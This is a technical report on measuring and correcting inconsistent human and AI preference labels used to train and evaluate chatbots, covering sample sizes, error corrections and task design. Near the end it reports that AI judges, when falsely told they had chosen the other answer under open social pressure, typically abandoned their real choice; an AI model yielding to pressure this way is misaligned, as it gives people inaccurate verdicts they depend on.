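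Chew and colleagues fitted such a model to labels from four annotators, who judged how one sentence relates to another in 500 cases and reviewed the labels two months later. The researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. On the logit scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. The odds of an error were therefore about 2.1 times as high for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only 1.35 times as high for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. The estimate for annotators is rough because there were only four, but clearer items would probably have helped more than better annotators.

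In generalizability theory, researchers use the same kind of breakdown to plan the next study, estimating how much each source of variation would shrink if they collected more items, runs or task designs. When Reiter and colleagues had language models label tweets, the standard deviation in the share labelled offensive was 0.75 percentage points from the sampling of tweets, 0.36 from repeated runs and 5.6 from the task design. The variances of independent sources add, so the total standard deviation for a given model is about 5.7 points. Labelling four times as many tweets would halve the variation from sampling but barely change the total. Averaging over four designs would halve the variation from task design and reduce the total to about 2.9. Reiter and colleagues add that comparing two designs can reveal that a result is sensitive to the design but cannot show the full range of results.

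### Sample sizes

Suppose the company wants to detect a small effect, such as a wording that moves the share choosing A from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. For 80 per cent power at the usual significance level, it needs about 1,570 independent judgments under each wording.

Judgments from the same person are not fully independent. *What Catches the Eye?* gives the standard adjustment:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

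where N is the number of judgments, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 50 judgments each and a correlation of only 0.02, the denominator is 1.98, so the company needs almost twice as many judgments.

| What the company wants to detect | Design | Judgments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52.5% against 47.5% | Separate groups, one judgment per person | 3,140 in total |
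| 52.5% against 47.5% | Separate groups, 50 judgments per person | 6,200, from 124 people |
| A net shift of 5 points, with 30% of verdicts changing | Each person judges the same pairs under both wordings | 1,880, from 38 people |
| 30% of verdicts changing across conditions against 20% on repeats | About 290 pairs of each kind, judged twice | 1,160 |
| A 5-point difference between two effects | Four separate groups, one judgment per person | 12,600 |

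The design in the third row needs the fewest judgments to detect a small shift, because personal tastes cancel out. The figure is based on the assumption that the wording affects everyone about equally. Any carry-over could also bias the result, and collecting more judgments would not remove that bias.

A company that can afford only 20 annotators and 50 judgments each can still run a useful test. Each annotator could see 20 pairs twice, eight pairs once and two pairs of identical answers. Repeating half of the 20 pairs unchanged and half under the other question would give 200 repeats of each kind. The test would probably detect a position effect if the first answer won at least 55 or 56 per cent of the time, which is about how often the first policy proposal won. It would probably also detect a net shift of about 11 points between the questions, or a rise in changed verdicts from 20 to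 32 per cent.

The test would often miss smaller effects, so a result that is not significant would not rule out an effect. If the measured net shift were 2 points, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −6 to 10, and the question could still matter.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to recruit more people and ask each for fewer judgments. If each person works under only one condition and judgments from the same person have a correlation of 0.02, then 1,000 judgments from 20 people are equivalent to about 505 independent ones, while 1,000 from 100 people are equivalent to about 847. But ten judgments per person leave little room to repeat items with others in between. A company that needs both many annotators and repeated items could give most annotators a short list without repeats and a smaller group a longer list with them.

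## What to do with answers that change

Suppose the company finds that many of its annotators' verdicts on medical answers change with the question. It still needs data to train a model, and the right remedy depends on why the verdicts changed. Statistical methods can remove random error around a stable preference, but they cannot show which of two preferences to use when the questions helped create both, or supply a preference where an annotator has none.

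### Correcting for error and known influences

Clayton and colleagues offer a simple correction for random error in choices between two options. Let t be the chance that someone reports the opposite of her preference. Such errors pull the recorded share towards one half, and the correction pushes it back:

corrected share = (recorded share − t) / (1 − 2t)

They estimate the error rate, t, from how often people repeat their choices, just as 68 per cent agreement in the memory study implied an error rate of 20 per cent. In their eight main surveys, people made the same choice again 73.0 to 80.7 per cent of the time. Agreement of 75 per cent implies a t of about 0.15, and correcting for that error raises a recorded share of 60 per cent to 64 per cent.

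The correction moves every share away from one half, which is right only if random error is the only problem. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the instructions lead 60 per cent of annotators to pick the more confident one. The correction would raise this to 64 per cent and make the bias worse. The correction also misleads if some annotators have no preference. If 36 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest choose at random, 68 per cent will choose A, and repeat agreement will also be 68 per cent. With a t of 0.2, the corrected share is 80 per cent, though only 36 per cent prefer A and nobody prefers B.

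Clayton and colleagues also assume that people who prefer A misreport as often as people who prefer B. They found that repeat agreement varies somewhat with who is answering, so comparing two groups requires repeat answers from both. Suppose 60 per cent of doctors and 58 per cent of patients choose answer A. If doctors misreport 5 per cent of the time and patients 20 per cent, the corrected shares are 61 and 63 per cent, which makes A more popular with the patients.

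When something specific pulls annotators in one direction, a model can estimate the pull. FactorBT, the model by Bugakova and colleagues that allows for reactions to irrelevant features, applies this formula to each worker:

P(A chosen) = m × P(A wins on merit) + (1 − m) × P(A wins on irrelevant features)

Here m is how often the worker judges on merit. The first probability comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second from her reactions to features the researchers listed.

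In one test, the researchers took 13,856 comparisons of how hard two passages were to read and added fake workers who always picked the first passage. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy held steady, even with as many fake workers as real ones. In another test, workers on a platform run by the search company Yandex compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's. Google should have won easily, but these workers tended to favour Yandex. The researchers again added fake workers, who always clicked on the left, and both FactorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model put Google ahead however many they added.

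The researchers also mixed fake workers who always clicked left with others who always chose Yandex. This time a simpler model, which estimates only how reliable each worker is, looked steadier than factorBT. The test may have favored the simpler model, because half of the fake workers always chose Yandex's page, which was the better one here.

To use factorBT, a company has to know what is swaying its annotators and be sure that it is irrelevant. Position is a safe choice, but length isn't, because a longer answer may be better if it contains a warning that the shorter one leaves out. A model set up to ignore length would also discount some of that advantage.

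### Keeping only what survives every condition

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a rule that never overrules a choice. It ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any of the conditions considered relevant. If an annotator picks A under one question and B under another, the rule leaves the pair undecided, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity.

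They prove that the rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so nobody can use it as a money pump. But the proof requires choices among three or more options as well as pairs. Someone might always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered two at a time. If she picks A when all three are on offer, she has chosen A with C available, so C no longer counts as better than A. A company that collects only pairwise comparisons has no three-way choice with which to break the cycle.

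The rule suits the view that questions help to create preferences. It should keep pairs in which one answer is better in every respect, but it may drop mixed pairs, which are often the ones on which a company most needs guidance. A reward model trained only on the remaining pairs would have to extrapolate from easier cases to score answers that trade accuracy against clarity.

Requiring that an answer never change is also harsh on people who make mistakes. An annotator who gives her usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give the same answer under four conditions only 52 per cent of the time, and under eight only 27 per cent. A company that asked once under each of four conditions would therefore discard about half the pairs on which she has a clear preference, and it would keep an eighth of the pairs judged by an annotator who tossed a coin. Repeating the question under each condition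 would help the company tell a real reversal from a slip.

### Estimating the preferences of consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, estimate what consistent people prefer even when each person answers only once. They use "frame" for any feature of the question that should not matter. Take the figures from the position example again, with 70 per cent choosing A under one frame and 60 per cent under the other. Suppose the first frame can only push people towards A. The 60 per cent who choose A without the push would also choose it with the push, and the 30 per cent who choose B despite the push would also choose B without it. The remaining 10 per cent follow the frame. Among the consistent 90 per cent, the share preferring A is

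60 / (60 + 30) = two thirds

This calculation rests on four assumptions. The first is that the frame does not change which option a person prefers. The second is that the frame people see is unrelated to what they would choose, which random assignment ensures. The third is that people who would make the same choice under both frames really prefer what they choose. The fourth is that nobody goes against the frame by choosing A only when the frame favours B.

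The third assumption fails if something misleads people under both frames. An annotator who trusts a confident but false answer, whichever side it is on, counts as consistent, so the method records her mistake as her preference.

The fourth fails whenever people make random errors, because someone may slip towards B under the frame that favours A and towards A under the other. Goldin and Reck show that people who go against the frame pull the estimate towards one half. If repeat agreement were 75 per cent, the company could first apply Clayton and colleagues' correction, which turns 70 and 60 per cent into 79 and 64. The estimate for consistent choosers then rises from two thirds to three quarters. The same two figures therefore support very different conclusions:

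| What the company estimates | Share preferring A |
| --- | --- |
| Plain average of the two frames | 65% |
| Consistent choosers | 67% |
| Consistent choosers, after correcting for error (t = 0.15) | 75% |
| Everyone, if nobody goes against the frame | 60% to 70% |
| Everyone, if some people may go against it | 30% to 100% |

The last range is very wide, but all of it is consistent with the data. Perhaps 30 per cent of people always choose A, nobody always chooses B, 40 per cent follow the frame and 30 per cent go against it. Then 70 per cent would also choose A under the frame that favours A, and 60 per cent under the frame that favours B. If everyone in the last two groups preferred B, only 30 per cent of people would prefer A, although a majority chose it under both frames.

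Even if nobody goes against the frame, the 10 per cent who follow it may differ from the rest. People who care a lot about a choice have more reason to resist the frame. If those who prefer A feel strongly and those who prefer B hardly mind, the easily swayed group will contain more people who prefer B. A trait such as education may also affect both what people prefer and how easily a frame sways them. Goldin and Reck found a link between preferences and susceptibility to the frame in data on workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others to opt out. Employees swayed by the default were more likely to prefer enrolling than those who chose consistently.

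One way to allow for possible differences between consistent choosers and people swayed by the frame is to estimate consistent choosers' preferences separately for each group of similar people, and assume that the others in the group share them. Another is to vary how easily the frame sways people, for example by putting a random half under time pressure. Suppose that without pressure, 60 per cent always choose A, 30 per cent always choose B and the frame sways the other 10 per cent. Under pressure, the two frames give 72 and 50 per cent for A, so 50 per cent always choose A, 28 per cent always choose B and the frame sways 22 per cent. Under pressure the frame sways another 12 per cent of people, and 10 of those 12 points come from people who choose A when they have time. The 10 per cent swayed even without pressure may lean towards A as well.

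Long answers complicate this method because annotators too rushed to finish reading may make the same mistake under both frames and so count as consistent.

Some people think that anyone whose choice follows the frame has no preference that ought to count. Goldin and Reck note that, on this view, the two-thirds figure for consistent choosers is the final answer.

### Improving the question

If people construct their preferences as they answer, a company can try to help them do it well. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code" and offer guidelines for reducing the faults that can arise in the process. They argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which answers users will like should have annotators judge answers under conditions similar to those users face,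 which may mean a quick read of a single answer. A company deciding how its chatbot ought to give medical advice should give annotators more time and information.

There is little evidence on how well such a code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial with two managers of oyster habitats, who practised the judgment tasks on a familiar decision before the real one. The weights they gave to different goals appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important attribute more weight in choices than in other tasks. But two people are too few to show that the procedure works for others.

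Somewhat better evidence supports breaking a question into parts. Clayton and colleagues asked people to choose between political candidates and also asked them directly about their party and two of the policies. About a week later, people repeated 79.5 per cent of their choices between candidates and 86.7 to 97.4 per cent of their answers to the direct questions. Asking annotators separately about accuracy and clarity may likewise produce steadier answers. However, the researchers expect direct questions to be a less valid guide to real choices, which involve trade-offs.

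Annotators need a way to say they have no preference. "Equally good" suits someone who has compared two answers and sees no difference, while "no opinion" suits someone who cannot judge the content, such as advice about drug interactions. If neither option is available, both annotators have to guess, and their guesses will look like preferences in the data.

AI judges show the same problem. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two older OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times. When they scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners, and on 28 per cent of the pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. But on about as many pairs, the verdict was the same all 50 times. Encouraging ties could therefore hide small differences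 that a judge can reliably detect. Annotators in a hurry may also use "no opinion" to skip difficult pairs, so the company should check how often each person uses it.

Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose and to rate their confidence, and checking their choices for consistency, but has not tested these measures. Other people could then see when a choice does not follow from the stated criteria. However, more consistent answers are not necessarily closer to what people want. People trained to judge delivery routes by points collected followed that rule even though they only partly agreed with it.

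### Deciding which condition counts

Someone still has to decide which question is better. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else has to choose for the person. A planner who must give her a red car or a green one can usefully ask which she would pick, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. Circumstances that belong only to the act of choosing should not count as features of the options.

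On this test, the side of the screen an answer appears on should not count, because a user who receives one answer sees no other beside it. Delivery speed is harder to classify. Users may care how quickly text appears, so speed could reasonably affect how much they like using a chatbot, but it should not affect a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude choices that people made without understanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic, which doesn't show that they prefer to be hit by a car. To identify such choices, Bernheim and Rangel want evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a test of what the person knew. An annotator who cannot recall that an answer told patients to double their dose has probably missed it, and the company has good reason to set her verdict aside.

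Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with accepting whichever answer people choose under most conditions. A researcher can invent any number of slightly different conditions, so counting them means little. A rare condition may also be the best one, as when only a few annotators learn whether the advice worked.

Letting annotators decide which of their answers should count does not solve the problem either, because their decision may depend on how the company asks. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that such decisions deserve special authority.

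The company usually decides which condition to use, and it may prefer the one that makes its model look good. In the shopping experiment, ratings collected before the outcome made a harmful chatbot look as good as a helpful one. A company can limit this problem by publishing its results under each condition, so that others can see which conclusions depend on its choice.

### Removing annotators or items

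Removing people who answer at random makes the remaining data more informative, but they are hard to identify. Suppose the company asks everyone ten repeated questions and keeps those who give the same answer as before on at least seven. It would remove 12 per cent of people whose true repeat rate is 80 per cent, and keep 17 per cent of those who answer by tossing a coin.

Attention checks can't replace asking the same question twice. Clayton and colleagues dropped respondents who failed an attention check, and the rest still changed about a quarter of their choices when asked again. The researchers found little evidence that inattention explained the low agreement between first and second answers.

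Filtering can also change whose views the data represent. Suppose 70 per cent of one group of annotators and 40 per cent of another, equally large group prefer answer A, so that 55 per cent prefer it overall. If a consistency filter keeps 80 per cent of the first group but only 40 per cent of the second, perhaps because many of its members are working in a second language, the overall figure rises to 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind. The company could restore the balance by giving the remaining members of the second group more weight, but that works only if they agree with the members the filter removed. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators judged requests more harmful than the others did, so a filter there could produce a stricter model.

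Bugakova and colleagues add that removing a biased worker wastes her good judgments, because some workers are biased only when tired or confused. Their model gives such a worker's judgments less weight but still uses them.

Dropping items has a similar drawback. If the company removes every pair on which annotators contradict themselves, repeat agreement will rise, and a reward model will probably score better on the remaining pairs. But users will still ask questions whose answers are hard to compare. The company would do better to label these pairs and keep them, train one model with them and one without, and have people compare the two models' answers to difficult questions.

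### Using AI annotators

Replacing annotators with AI models can seem to avoid the problem, because a model does not get tired, and a company can clear the model's memory and ask it the same question under every condition at little cost. Reiter and colleagues did this in a study published in September 2026, using seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral to label the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity*.

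The 12 task designs combined three choices. The models answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech separately, or together in either order. They saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and in half the designs they also had to say how confident they were. The definitions were the same in every design. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question.

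| Comparison | Median kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 probably understates the effect of design. The researchers calculated the second figure by comparing the most common of three labels under each design, which removes some of the random variation that the first figure includes. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was unreliable even under a fixed design, with kappas as low as 0.19.

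The estimated share of tweets containing hate speech ranged from 14.5 per cent under one combination of model and design to 53.0 per cent under another. For a given model, the standard deviation across designs was 5.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech. For people, it was 3.3 and 2.7 points across the five versions of the task they had completed. Part of this gap comes from designs that asked the models how confident they were, which none of the people had been asked. Without those designs, the models' figures fall to 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones. These ratios are rough because the people and the models still did not work under identical designs.

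No single adjustment would fix this, because the same change affected the models differently. Showing tweets in batches made three models label more tweets as hate speech and four label fewer. Asking for confidence, which was meant to help assess the labels, raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points on average.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that stated confidence cannot replace a comparison of designs, though their figures suggest it is still of some use. On average, the models' confidence was within about five or six points of how often a label matched the one they gave under another design, but 11 to 16 points from how often it matched the human majority. Confidence may therefore predict a model's consistency across designs fairly well, but its agreement with people poorly. The models' confidence also depended on the design, falling by 6.6 points for offensive language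 when tweets came in batches.

The study covered only one kind of task, included no models from Anthropic or Google, and did not vary the wording of the prompts. When Yagubyan varied the wording, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

Other tests have also found AI judges unstable. Wu falsely told 15 judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, but under open social pressure the typical judge abandoned its real choice in 91 per cent of trials. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges often found a violation when they checked a chatbot's reply against a single rule, but found no violation when the same rule was part of a longer list.

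A company can average an AI annotator's verdicts over many designs far more cheaply than a person's. Averaging would reduce the variation between designs but would not remove a bias that the model shows under all of them. The company would still need people's judgments to check whether the average matches what people prefer.
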